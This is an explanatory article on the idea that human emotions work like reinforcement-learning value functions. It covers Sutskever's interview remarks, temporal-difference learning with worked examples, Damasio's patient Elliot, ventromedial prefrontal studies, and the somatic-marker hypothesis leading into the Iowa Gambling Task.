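# Emotions as value functions in human learning and decision-making

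## The suggestion and what a value function is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many such programs contain a value function, a learned prediction of how much reward is still to come, which lets them estimate how well things are going before the final result. The proposal is that human emotions play a similar role. On this view, a sinking feeling halfway through a negotiation is a forecast that it will end badly, and people use such forecasts to choose what to do and to learn from what they did. Neuroscientists have worked with related ideas since the 1990s. A recent version comes from Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence.

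### What Sutskever said

In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published on 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what in human life might correspond to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. Childhood was one candidate and evolution another. Sutskever thought evolution might have given people something that pre-training does not, and described a patient he had read about who lost his emotional processing after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate, could solve little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he didn't feel sad, angry or animated. He also became extremely bad at making decisions. He took hours to choose socks and handled his money very badly. Sutskever asked what this implies about the role of built-in emotions in making a person "a viable agent".

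He did not name the patient, but the details resemble those of a patient described by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. The story as he told it also does not establish whether the man lost only emotion. If the injury also impaired his planning, for example, that may have caused the bad decisions.

Patel said the missing faculty sounded like an "almost value function-like thing" that indicates what the end reward of a decision will be, and wondered whether a language model might pick it up from pre-training. Sutskever said it could, but that this was not obvious. When Patel asked for the machine-learning analogy for emotions, Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing", but added that no great analogy exists because value functions did not play a prominent role in what people were doing at the time. A few minutes later, he said that the case perhaps suggests that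 emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hard-coded, and that people perhaps need this to be effective in the world.

These remarks contain three claims, and some could be true while others are false. The strongest is that emotions are a value function. If so, an emotion should rise and fall with the outcome a person has reason to expect, and experience should correct it when it turns out wrong. A weaker claim is that emotions modulate a value function. In that case, the learned estimate could be somewhere else in the brain, with fear lowering it and enthusiasm raising it, and a person without emotions would still have the estimate. The third claim is about viability. People might need emotions in order to function even if emotions forecast nothing, for instance because emotions bring deliberation to an end. The story of the patient, taken at face value,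 supports the viability claim for humans. It supports the claim that emotions are a value function only if what the man lost was a forecast, and nothing in the story as Sutskever told it establishes that.

Another part of the conversation also counts against the boldest reading. Patel found it impressive that emotions are so useful while being fairly simple. Sutskever agreed that they are simple, perhaps enough for someone to map them out in a form humans understand. He saw a trade-off between complexity and robustness, in which complex things can be very useful but simple things stay useful across a very broad range of situations. He said most of our emotions evolved in our mammal ancestors, with a little fine-tuning in hominids, and still serve us well in a very different world. He also said they can go wrong and gave the example of hunger, which misguides people where food is abundant,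 though he was unsure whether hunger counts as an emotion. But mechanisms as simple as emotions can hardly contain the knowledge needed to tell a good mortgage from a bad one. That knowledge has to be stored elsewhere, with the emotion somehow attached to it, which fits "modulates" much better than "is".

Later in the interview, Sutskever said that a value function will make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything you can do with one you can also do without it, only more slowly. He thought the more fundamental problem was that models generalize far worse than people do.

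### Reward, return, policy and value

Reinforcement learning describes a learner as an agent in some state s. The agent takes an action a, receives a number r and moves to a new state s′, and the cycle repeats. The state can be a chess position, the readings of a robot's sensors, or everything a language model has written so far in answer to a question.

The number r is the reward, which defines what the agent is trying to get, so whoever sets up the problem has to choose it carefully. For chess, the natural choice is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. An agent that also earned reward for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when that loses the game.

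What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the total reward from a given moment on. Usually later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Much of the field relies on the fact that the return at each step equals the next reward plus γ times the return at the following step, or Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁.

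A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions; in general it assigns a probability to each action in each state. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows the policy from there. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the available actions, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each one. The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average in that state. A value function is V or Q, or in practice a learned approximation to one of them, since an agent almost never knows the true expectations. In systems that store the policy in one network and the value function in another, engineers call the value network the critic.

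A value depends on both the state and the policy. A chess position with a forced win in nine moves is worth nearly 1 to a grandmaster and perhaps 0.6 to a club player who will not find the win. If emotions are value estimates, two people in identical circumstances could feel quite differently and both be right, because they will act differently.

Reward and value are both numbers that are high when things are good, but they can differ for the same event. A visit to the dentist has a low reward, because it hurts, and can still have a high value, because months without toothache follow. More fundamentally, a value is a prediction of future reward, so later events can show it to be too high or too low, while the reward itself cannot be mistaken in this way. A designer can choose a reward that does not match what they wanted, but that is a fault in the problem and not in the agent's estimate.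 The prediction error is a third quantity, the difference between what the agent expected a moment ago and what it has reason to expect now. It is zero whenever things go as expected, however large the reward.

Patel and Sutskever do not always distinguish these quantities in the interview. When Patel later discussed the drives that the brainstem imposes on the rest of the brain, he said he did not know whether "value function" or "reward function" was the more accurate name. Sutskever at another point called human beings "semi-RL agents", who pursue a reward until emotions make them tire of it and turn to a different one. An emotion that works this way changes what the person pursues rather than predicting whether the person will get it.

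### Learning before the result arrives

An agent can learn values in an obvious way. It plays an episode to the end, notes the return that followed each state, and moves its old estimate some fraction of the way toward that return:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

Here α (alpha) is the step size, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. Methods of this type go by the name Monte Carlo, and they can do nothing until the episode is over, because only then is G available. Temporal-difference learning uses the property of returns given above to avoid the wait. Since the return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after that, the agent can put its own estimate V(s′) in place of the part it has not yet seen:

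V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, also called the temporal-difference error, and the agent can compute it one step after leaving s. Correcting one estimate with a later one is called bootstrapping. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods as two foundational paradigms of the field.

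Bootstrapping learns one guess from another, but mathematicians have proved that its estimates converge to the true values if the policy is fixed, the table has one entry per state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. No one has a general proof that bootstrapping converges faster than learning from complete outcomes, though in practice it usually does on tasks that involve chance.

A small example shows the mechanics. Take a chain of four states, s₁ to s₄, where each step leads to the next state and the step out of s₄ ends the episode with a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0, and γ = 0.9. The true values follow by working backwards. From s₄ the agent gets 1 immediately, so V(s₄) = 1. One step earlier the same reward counts for 0.9, then for 0.81, and at the start of the chain for 0.729. Now let an agent that knows nothing, with every estimate at 0, learn these values by the temporal-difference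 rule, with α = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Estimates | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, every error is zero until the reward arrives, so only the estimate for s₄ changes. On the second run, the agent moves from s₃ to s₄, which now has an estimated value of 1, and the error at s₃ is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Each run changes the estimate one state further back. Once the estimates are right, every error is zero, including the one at the moment of reward: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the reward is missing on a later run, the error at the last step is −1, even though the agent receives 0 there, as it does at every other step.

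The Monte Carlo method is quicker on this chain. With the same step size, it would get all four values right after a single run, because the discounted return from each state equals its true value. Bootstrapping helps when the agent has already learned something. Suppose it later starts from an unfamiliar state that leads straight into s₃. After one step it can assign the new state a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, without going to the end of the chain, because V(s₃) already reflects past experience. In this sense, a value function stores earlier results that the agent can apply to new situations, and its estimates are only as good as those results.

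Sutskever's example was chess. A player who loses a piece through an oversight knows at once that the move was bad, without playing out the game. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, with no discounting, the value of a position is the estimated chance of winning. Suppose this value is 0.8 before the blunder and 0.3 after the opponent's reply. The move brought no reward, so the player immediately gets a prediction error of 0 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5.

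The contrast with waiting for the final result is sharpest if the player still wins because the opponent also blunders. A learner that relies only on the final result would compare the win with its earlier estimate, get 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, and mildly reinforce the bad move. Such accidents average out, but only over thousands of games. Working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as the horizon grows, meaning that more steps lie between an action and the result used to evaluate it.

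Good moves can precede a bad one, so Sutskever went a little too far when he added that whatever came before the lost piece must have been bad too. The moves before the blunder had led to a position worth 0.8, and the one-step error counts against the move that lost that value. Later updates do take some value from earlier positions if this player tends to go wrong in positions of that kind. Losing a piece isn't always bad either, since a sound sacrifice gives up a piece and raises the chance of winning. Whether a move was bad depends on the estimate for the whole position, which takes a lot of chess knowledge to produce.

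### A thousand steps of thinking

The application Sutskever cared about was training reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. He described a simple method, which he thought was roughly how OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned. In this method, the model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands or hundreds of thousands of actions or thoughts before it produces a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every action along the way, so the model learns nothing until it has produced a solution.

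Suppose the model is working on a math problem or a program, picks a direction, and concludes after a thousand steps that it is unpromising. Sutskever said that a value function could give the model a signal about its original choice at that moment, long before it has a final answer, and make it less likely to choose a similar direction in a similar situation. He called this a reward signal, but in the terms defined above it is a prediction error, because nobody has graded the work yet and the reward is still zero. If the estimated chance of solving the problem was 0.6 when the model chose the direction and 0.2 when it gave up on it, the prediction error without discounting is −0.4.

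The one-step rule would not carry this signal back to the moment of choice, since it moves information back only one step at a time, as in the table. The learner needs a multi-step version of the rule, which compares the estimate at the moment of choice with the estimate n steps later (here, n = 1,000), plus any rewards in between. To learn from such distant outcomes, the learner must also discount them very little or not at all. At γ = 0.99, a common setting for short tasks, a reward a thousand steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004, and at γ = 0.999 by about 0.37.

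In one respect, a line of reasoning is harder to evaluate than a chess move, because a model can abandon it and try another, while a chess player cannot take back a blunder. The model's chance of solving the problem may then be hardly lower than before, or even higher if ruling out the wrong approach was useful. A good critic would therefore have to account for how well the model recovers from dead ends. Patel raised a related worry, which he traced to DeepSeek's paper on R1, that it may be hard to learn to predict the value of a half-finished chain of thought. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He said it might be difficult, but he fully expected people to use value functions in future, if they were not already.

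Both of his examples are about learning, whereas the patient had trouble making decisions. An agent can consult a value function when choosing, by taking the action with the highest Q(s,a), or the trainer can use it only as a critic, to improve a separate policy. A critic used only in training can be deleted afterward without changing how the agent acts. If emotions were a critic of that kind, a man who lost them in adulthood would have trouble learning new things but would still choose his socks as he always had. The patient could no longer choose, so if emotions carry values at all, the brain must consult them when making a decision. The remark that one can do everything without a value function, only more slowly, therefore does not straightforwardly apply to him. It is about how fast a policy improves in training, and it is true of training because some methods, such as evolutionary search,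 find good policies by comparing the total results of whole episodes without ever estimating a value.

### Emotion, feeling, mood and valence

Emotion is much less clearly defined than a value function, and psychologists have not agreed on a definition. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* mentions a survey of 92 definitions and 9 sceptical statements about the concept. According to the same review, most researchers who study humans accept some version of a componential view, in which an emotion is a loosely coordinated change in subjective experience, attention and appraisal, readiness to act, outward expression, and the state of the body and nervous system.

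A feeling is the conscious experience alone. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* uses the word this way and leaves open whether some animals have emotional states without any feelings. The distinction matters for the value-function idea because a brain could compute and use a forecast that its owner does not feel. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* explains that an emotion is usually short and about something, such as a dog or an insult, while a mood lasts longer and need not be about anything in particular. An estimate V(s) attached to one situation looks more like an emotion than a mood.

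Valence is how good or bad a state is, on a scale from displeasure to pleasure. The same review treats it as independent of arousal, which runs from calm to activated, so anger and sadness are both unpleasant but differ greatly in arousal. Of all these terms, valence is closest to the output of a value function, a single number that is higher when things are better. Walle and Dukes (2023), in *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence*, drew on earlier literature and an informal survey of affective scientists, and found that researchers who agree that valence is essential to emotion disagree about what it is.

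## Patients who kept their intelligence but decided badly

The published case closest to Sutskever's story of an unnamed patient is EVR, a man Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio wrote in more detail about a patient he called Elliot, who is almost certainly the same man. In both accounts, the patient has the same kind of tumor, loses his savings in a business venture, divorces twice, and finishes a well-known card-sorting test in exactly 70 sorts.

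### EVR, or Elliot

EVR was a successful 35-year-old accountant when his personality began to change. He had severe headaches and trouble concentrating, and other people had to finish or correct his work. The cause was a meningioma, a usually benign tumor that grows from the membranes around the brain. It had grown to the size of a small orange and was pushing both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had destroyed.

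Later scans showed damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. On the right, the damage extended to the white matter at the core of the lobe, which carries the cortex's connections, so a large part of the right frontal cortex no longer worked. The regions that control movement and language were undamaged.

His intellect also seemed intact. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, report that two years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance (largely nonverbal) IQ of 108 and a memory quotient of 140, on scales where 100 is average. In the card-sorting test, the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning, for instance from color to shape, and the patient has to notice and switch. People with frontal damage often keep using the old rule, but EVR had no trouble. He could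 also make sensible estimates from limited knowledge, as in a test with questions like how many giraffes there are in New York City. His results on a personality questionnaire were normal. One clinic concluded that his problems were psychological and recommended psychotherapy. He lost his claim to disability benefits until Damasio explained that the cause was neurological.

Outside the clinic, he ignored his friends' advice and put all his savings into a partnership with a former coworker who had a bad reputation. He lost everything. Employers fired him for lateness and disorganization. His wife left him. He remarried despite the opposition of family and friends, and that marriage also failed.

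He spent enormous amounts of time on small matters. When he had a client's papers to sort, Damasio writes, he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date, size or relevance, or spend the whole day reading one of them. According to Loring and Meador, he could take all day to shave and wash his hair, and he closely studied brands, prices and ways to buy before making even a minor purchase. He also refused to throw away dead houseplants, six broken fans and five broken television sets.

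### What the retelling changed

If Elliot is the man Sutskever had read about, the retelling is right about the good test results and the terrible financial decisions but wrong about the cause of the damage, which was a tumor and the operation to remove it, not a stroke or an accident. The long time spent choosing socks does not appear in Damasio's chapter on Elliot or in Loring and Meador's summary, but it might well be true, since Elliot could need an afternoon to choose a filing principle.

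Elliot's emotions were severely flattened but not completely lost, and the claim that he felt none is the more important error. Damasio talked with him for many hours and never saw sadness, impatience or frustration. Elliot described the ruin of his life like an uninvolved spectator, and said that subjects which used to stir him no longer did. But he still had a quiet sense of humor, and on rare occasions he got angry, briefly and without holding a grudge. When he played a card game in the laboratory, he wanted to win. Because he still had some emotion, it is unclear how much of his trouble came from the emotion he had lost.

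People who retell the case tend to drop such qualifications. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, an online commentary, describes the patient as "a guy" who "lost all his emotions". It uses the case to illustrate how robust evolution's designs can be, since he remained fine in many ways, whereas Sutskever drew nearly the opposite lesson.

Such patients can still make some decisions well. Damasio describes another man with ventromedial damage who drove to the laboratory on icy roads. A driver ahead of him skidded, panicked, braked and slid into a ditch. The patient remembered the correct procedure for ice and drove calmly across the same patch. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The man spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each one, including other engagements and the possible weather. When the researchers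 told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine.

The two dates were about equally good, so a more accurate estimate of their values would hardly have helped him. He seems to have lacked any sense that the comparison was no longer worth his time. One can describe this as a failure of valuation, because thinking for another minute is itself an action with a value, which he overestimated. But it fits equally well with the viability claim, on which emotions may simply end deliberation.

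### Knowing without feeling

Elliot's failures would need no emotional explanation if he had forgotten how people behave or how events usually unfold. To test this, Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver gave him five tasks about social life, and Saver and Damasio published the results in 1991. As Damasio describes them, the first task required Elliot to find ways out of awkward situations, such as having broken a spouse's flower pot. The second tested whether he would think of consequences without prompting, for example when a bank teller hands over too much money. In the third, he had to work out how a person could reach a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighborhood. In the fourth, he had to pick the most likely next scene for each of 30 cartoons. The last was an interview about moral dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life.

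Elliot did as well as healthy people on the first four tasks, and better at considering consequences. His moral reasoning was at a level that only a minority of American men reach. So he could list the available actions and predict where each would lead, which is much of what an agent needs for planning. After producing many workable options in one session, he remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

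Damasio suspected that Elliot's cold reasoning kept him from assigning different values to different options. In reinforcement learning terms, this would mean that Q(s,a) had become nearly the same for every action a. That explains his dithering over papers very well, but it explains the lost savings less directly, because a person with no preference might just as easily have kept the money in the bank. To explain the loss, one would have to add that his friends' warnings no longer counted against the venture, while something else, perhaps its immediate attraction, still counted for it. Damasio also considered whether Elliot was unable to hold the options in mind steadily enough to choose among them. Elliot had passed the usual tests of working memory, but Damasio thought a subtler defect was possible.

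Elliot's results show that he had the relevant knowledge and could use it on these tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether he could keep using it through weeks of negotiation with a dubious business partner. The tasks used only words or cartoons, and no money or friendship was at stake. Only the moral interview required him to make a choice, and in no task did another person react to his decision in a way that created a new problem.

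In a separate experiment, published in 1990, Damasio, Daniel Tranel and Hanna Damasio looked for bodily signs of the missing emotion. When something stirs a person, the nervous system increases sweating, usually too little to notice, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. The researchers measured this change by passing a weak current between two electrodes on the skin. They compared patients with frontal damage, patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and healthy people of similar age and education. They first checked that the response still worked. A sudden noise or a deep breath produced normal responses in everyone, including the frontal patients.

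The participants then sat still and watched hundreds of slides, mostly bland scenery or abstract patterns, with an occasional disturbing picture. The healthy people and the patients with damage elsewhere responded strongly to the disturbing pictures. Damasio reports that the frontal patients' recordings were flat. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with other pictures and other participants, and when they retested the same participants later.

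Inattention cannot explain this, because the patients could describe the pictures afterward and recall roughly when each had appeared. They also knew that a picture of a killing was horrible and that one should feel sorry for the victim. One patient said without being asked that the pictures should have disturbed him but had not.

This is good evidence that recognizing something as bad and reacting to it are separable in the brain, but it is weaker evidence about value functions. Sweating tracks arousal, so it cannot show whether a surprise was good or bad, and looking at a slide involves no decision. The patients could still evaluate the pictures in words, so they had not lost every judgment of good and bad. If the flat recordings and the ruined finances have a common cause, it might be that these verbal judgments no longer reached whatever brain system makes choices.

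### Choosing between two colors

Real decisions such as Elliot's investment involve risk, learning from losses, resisting immediate temptation and judging other people. If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps to assign values, damage to it should disturb even a choice that involves none of these. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2007 by asking patients which of two famous people, colors or foods they preferred. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, 2012) summarizes the experiment. The choices were hypothetical and had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether the answers were consistent with one another.

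Someone who prefers blue to green and green to red should also prefer blue to red. Preferences are always transitive in this way if the person gives each color a single number and always picks the color with the higher one. Fellows and Farah found that patients with ventromedial damage violated transitivity more often than patients whose frontal damage had spared that region, and concluded that the effect was specific to damage there.

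The patients may still have had preferences despite these violations. Suppose someone has a true order among three colors but picks the better of any two only with probability p, independently each time. The three choices then form a circle with probability p(1 − p), which is about 5 percent for a person who is right 95 percent of the time, 16 percent for one who is right 80 percent of the time, and 25 percent for one who tosses a coin. Patients would therefore make more circular choices if they still had values but these had become noisier, or if they read their values less reliably when comparing two options.

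The result is important because it shows that the patients decided badly even without the uncertainty that surrounds most of their failures in life. Fellows and Farah, quoted in the short online article *Prefrontal decision making*, conclude that the region is necessary for "certain as well as uncertain decision making". In 2011, Camille and colleagues offered patients real food, and Henri-Bhargava reports that those with ventromedial damage again made choices that did not consistently maximize the food's value to them.

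Henri-Bhargava found that damage to the region made simple judgments of preference less accurate but no slower, which does not fit easily with the story of the socks. Patients evidently do not agonize over two options on a table. Their endless deliberation may therefore depend on open-ended problems, in which they can always think of another consideration, such as the weather on the day of an appointment.

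Neither these experiments nor the skin recordings show that emotional reactions produce preferences. The experiments connect a brain region to consistent preference, and the recordings connect much the same region to emotional reactions. A person can prefer blue to green with hardly any feeling, and the patients' inconsistency with colors suggests that the region does something more general than making people dread bad outcomes.

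### Damage in infancy

EVR lived normally for about three decades before his tumor appeared. By then he had learned how to treat colleagues and what happens to people who invest with dishonest partners. Someone who suffers similar damage as a baby has not yet learned any of this, so comparing the two can help to separate two roles a value signal might have, guiding a person's present choices and supporting learning over years.

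Loring and Meador describe two such people, neither of whom could hold a job. A car ran over the first, a girl, at 15 months, and she seemed to recover within days. At three, she did not respond normally to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and from shops and abused others verbally and physically. She had a baby at 18 and was insensitive to its needs. The second, a boy, had a tumor removed from his right frontal lobe at three months. He was less disruptive at school but lacked motivation, and as an adult he threatened and sometimes assaulted people, committed petty thefts and lied, often for no apparent reason. He also fathered a child and did nothing for it.

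Both patients had normal basic intellectual abilities. They grew up in stable homes with parents who devoted a lot of time to them, and their siblings turned out well, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation for their behavior. They behaved worse than people injured as adults, who mostly harm themselves through their decisions and seldom steal or attack anyone.

The two patients with early brain damage differed most clearly from Elliot on tests like those he had passed easily. They came up with few solutions to social problems and gave little thought to consequences. They approached moral dilemmas mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. They apparently had never learned the right answers, whereas Elliot knew them but did not act on them.

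Reinforcement learning could explain the contrast. A critic that works throughout childhood trains other parts of the system, and those parts keep what they learned if the critic fails later. This would explain why Elliot could still talk sensibly about ethics and money. If the critic is missing from the start, the training goes wrong. But the region must do more than train other parts, because Elliot's choices got worse as soon as he recovered from surgery.

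Adult patients also fail to learn, so the contrast is less clear than it sounds. Elliot saw the disastrous results of his decisions and went on making similar ones. It's also unclear whether the early patients lacked predictions of reward or part of the reward itself. A child might fail to learn from a scolding because she doesn't mind it, or because she minds it but can't predict the next one. Both early patients had normal skin responses to a sudden loud noise but did not develop them before risky choices in a gambling task, which suggests that they lacked the predictions. But a loud noise is a much cruder punishment than a parent's disappointment, and the girl's indifference to punishment at three fits the explanation that part of the reward itself was missing.

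The evidence also comes from only two patients, whose injuries differed. The girl had damage on both sides of the brain that included the ventromedial region, while the boy had damage only on the right, which extended well beyond that region to the outer surface of the frontal lobe. Researchers knew of two earlier patients with lifelong behavioral problems but had no precise map of the damage in either. Another comparison does suggest that this part of the brain is hard to replace. Children who lose the whole left cerebral cortex at a similar age, including the language areas, seem to grow up with language problems that are milder than these two patients' social problems.

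### From damage to function

Individual cases are open to interpretation, and doctors have given opposite accounts of the same patients. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his frontal lobes in 1848, is now the standard example of personality change after brain damage. Loring and Meador point out that for 20 years he was usually cited as a man who had recovered completely. The surgeon Henry Bigelow, who did not believe that particular mental faculties are located in particular parts of the brain, had examined him and pronounced him well. Of 14 discussions of Gage in American medical journals before 1868, 11 relied on Bigelow and none mentioned a change in behavior. Gage's own doctor, John Harlow, did not publish a detailed account of how Gage had become fitful, profane and unreliable until 1868.

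An even odder case is KM, a man who fractured his skull at 16 and damaged both frontal lobes. Damasio presents him as someone whose personality never matured because the injury came too early. Loring and Meador report that after the injury KM had severe epilepsy and became violent, stubborn and destructive. When he was 27, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the frontal lobes on both sides, and KM improved. He became considerate and well liked in his village, served in the army until a seizure ended his service, and managed his money adequately. Loring and Meador explain that diseased tissue had been disturbing the healthy brain around it, so removing it did less harm than leaving it in. When a patient's symptoms follow a tumor, an operation or epilepsy, one cannot simply assume that they show what the missing tissue normally does.

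Studying groups of patients helps, but the damage is rarely confined to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in every patient. According to the review article *The Functional Neuroanatomy of Decision-Making*, many studies of decision-making included people whose damage from tumors, strokes or head injuries spread well beyond that region. Elliot's damage also spread well beyond it on the right side.

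By 1994 Damasio had studied twelve patients with damage like Elliot's, and all of them combined flat emotion with bad decisions. This makes coincidence unlikely, but it does not show that the flat emotion caused the bad decisions. If the tissue for feeling and the tissue for weighing options lie close together, a single tumor will damage both. Damasio had a partial answer: damage elsewhere, for instance in the area on the right side of the brain that receives sensations from the body, can produce the same combination. This makes it less likely that the two symptoms occur together only because the tissues are neighbors. However, patients with damage there also have problems such as paralysis, so they are less clear evidence than Elliot. The most informative patients would be people with emotions as flat as his who still run their lives well, or people who decide as badly as he did but have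 normal feelings.

A critic of Sutskever's inference could accept these observations but object that the damage may have impaired thinking directly. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) reviewed studies of patients with ventromedial damage and list problems with imagining the future, thinking about what might have been, memory, empathy and recognizing emotions. Weakened emotion might then be a result of impaired thinking rather than its cause. A person has to imagine bankruptcy to dread it, so someone who cannot picture it vividly may feel little dread. Elliot's good results on the social tasks are evidence against this explanation in his case, although listing the consequences of an act in words probably takes less imagination than foreseeing one's own ruin.

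The objection assumes that thinking and feeling are separate enough for damage to impair one and spare the other, which some neuroscientists doubt. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (Verweij, Senior and colleagues, 2015) cites Luiz Pessoa's conclusion that words like "cognition" and "emotion" are convenient labels that do not correspond to divisions in the brain. If he is right, there may be no definite answer to whether Elliot lost his emotions or part of his reason, and it is more useful to ask which computation he lost. Fellows proposed in a 2007 review, summarized by NEJM Clinician, that the region represents how much an option is worth at the moment, relative to the alternatives and given the person's internal state. A fault in that computation could lead to both circular preferences among colors and the bankruptcy of a building company. Feelings might be one of the computation's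 inputs or one of its effects.

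## The somatic-marker theory and the gambling task that tested it

To explain what patients like Elliot had lost, Damasio proposed that when people consider an option, their brains revive a trace of the bodily state that followed similar choices in the past, and that this trace marks the option as good or bad. He called it a somatic marker, after the Greek word for body. According to this theory, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex removes the markers but spares knowledge and logic. To test the theory, his group at the University of Iowa invented a card game. It became so popular that Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task*, found more than 800 articles on it in a medical database.

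### From an outcome to a marker

Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance who never pays it back. When she realizes this, her heart races and her stomach tightens, and the somatosensory cortices, the parts of her brain that monitor the body, register the change. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposed that the brain then stores the facts of the episode in memory systems spread over much of the cortex. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores only a link between situations of this type and the bodily state that came with them, because the brain can reproduce the state itself when needed.

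A year later, another charming person offers her a deal. She recalls what she knows about such offers and imagines how this one might turn out. At almost the same moment, her ventromedial cortex activates regions that control the body's emotional responses, such as the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe. The old state can return in two ways. In what Damasio called the body loop, her heart and stomach change, and her brain senses the change. In the "as-if" loop, the signal bypasses the body and goes to the somatosensory cortices, which adopt the pattern they would show if the body had changed. Damasio believed that the body loop came first, in evolution and in each person's development, and that adults mostly use the as-if loop.

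The revived pattern accompanies the imagined outcome and marks it as bad. If she notices it, she has a bad feeling about the deal, which acts as an alarm. If she doesn't, it may still bias her thinking, for instance through neurotransmitters such as dopamine. Either way, she can reject some options before thinking them through, which leaves fewer to compare by reasoning. Damasio suggested that markers also strengthen attention and working memory, so the relevant facts stay in mind.

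Damasio wrote that without markers, the options become "virtually equalized", and a person has to reason about every combination of option and outcome, which is slow and may ignore past experience. He added that random and impulsive decisions are a related pattern, so the theory could explain both Elliot's investment and his indecision. But if one defect can cause both endless deliberation and rashness, the theory needs to specify when a patient will show each, and Damasio did not specify this.

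Damasio did make a definite prediction about simple stimuli. A sudden noise can trigger the amygdala without the cortex, so patients should respond normally to a bang but not to a picture whose meaning they have to work out. The skin recordings described in the previous section match this prediction, but he already had them when he made it.

### Markers as learned values

Most of these steps have a counterpart in reinforcement learning. The bodily state after the unpaid loan serves as the reward. Storing the link is like updating a value estimate, and reviving the state is like looking that estimate up. The bias on her choice corresponds to a policy that favors higher-valued actions.

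She looks up the estimate for an outcome she has only imagined, so she is best compared to an agent that plans. Such an agent predicts the state s′ that an action would lead to, then uses V(s′) instead of working out everything that might follow. Chess programs do this when they look several moves ahead and evaluate the position they reach. On this reading, Elliot could still predict outcomes and had lost only the ability to evaluate them.

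The comparison fails in several places, most seriously because Damasio gave no learning rule. He described a link to the emotion "usually associated" with a type of situation, which could mean the most frequent emotion, the average or the most recent. These can differ greatly when an option is pleasant nine times out of ten and ruinous the tenth time. He also did not say whether one marker can be learned from another. A value function that bootstraps learns some estimates from others, so if the acquaintance stops answering the phone, the estimate for having lent the money falls long before the loan is due. A person's dread at the unanswered calls could train the earlier marker in the same way, and nothing in the theory rules this out.

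A bodily state also contains more information than a value does. Fear and disgust may be equally unpleasant but affect the heart and stomach differently, so the brain would have to convert them to a common scale before it could compare a frightening option with a disgusting one. Values are already on a common scale. Finally, markers have effects that a value estimate does not have by itself, such as keeping a thought in working memory. A designer could make an agent's values control its attention, but this would require an additional mechanism.

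### The four decks

By the early 1990s, Damasio's group had patients who could no longer manage their lives but passed every laboratory test the group had. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, designed a game to detect the problem. The player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards that look the same. The experimenter tells the player to make as much profit as possible by turning over one card at a time, switching decks whenever they like. The player doesn't know that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, which the experimenter announces only after the player turns the card.

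| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Players cannot realistically tally their wins and losses from each deck. Bechara and his colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, but even they could not give the net gain or loss for each deck.

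A very simple learner can do without the accounts. It has one estimate V for each deck, starting at 0, and after each card it corrects the estimate for that deck by a tenth of the error:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

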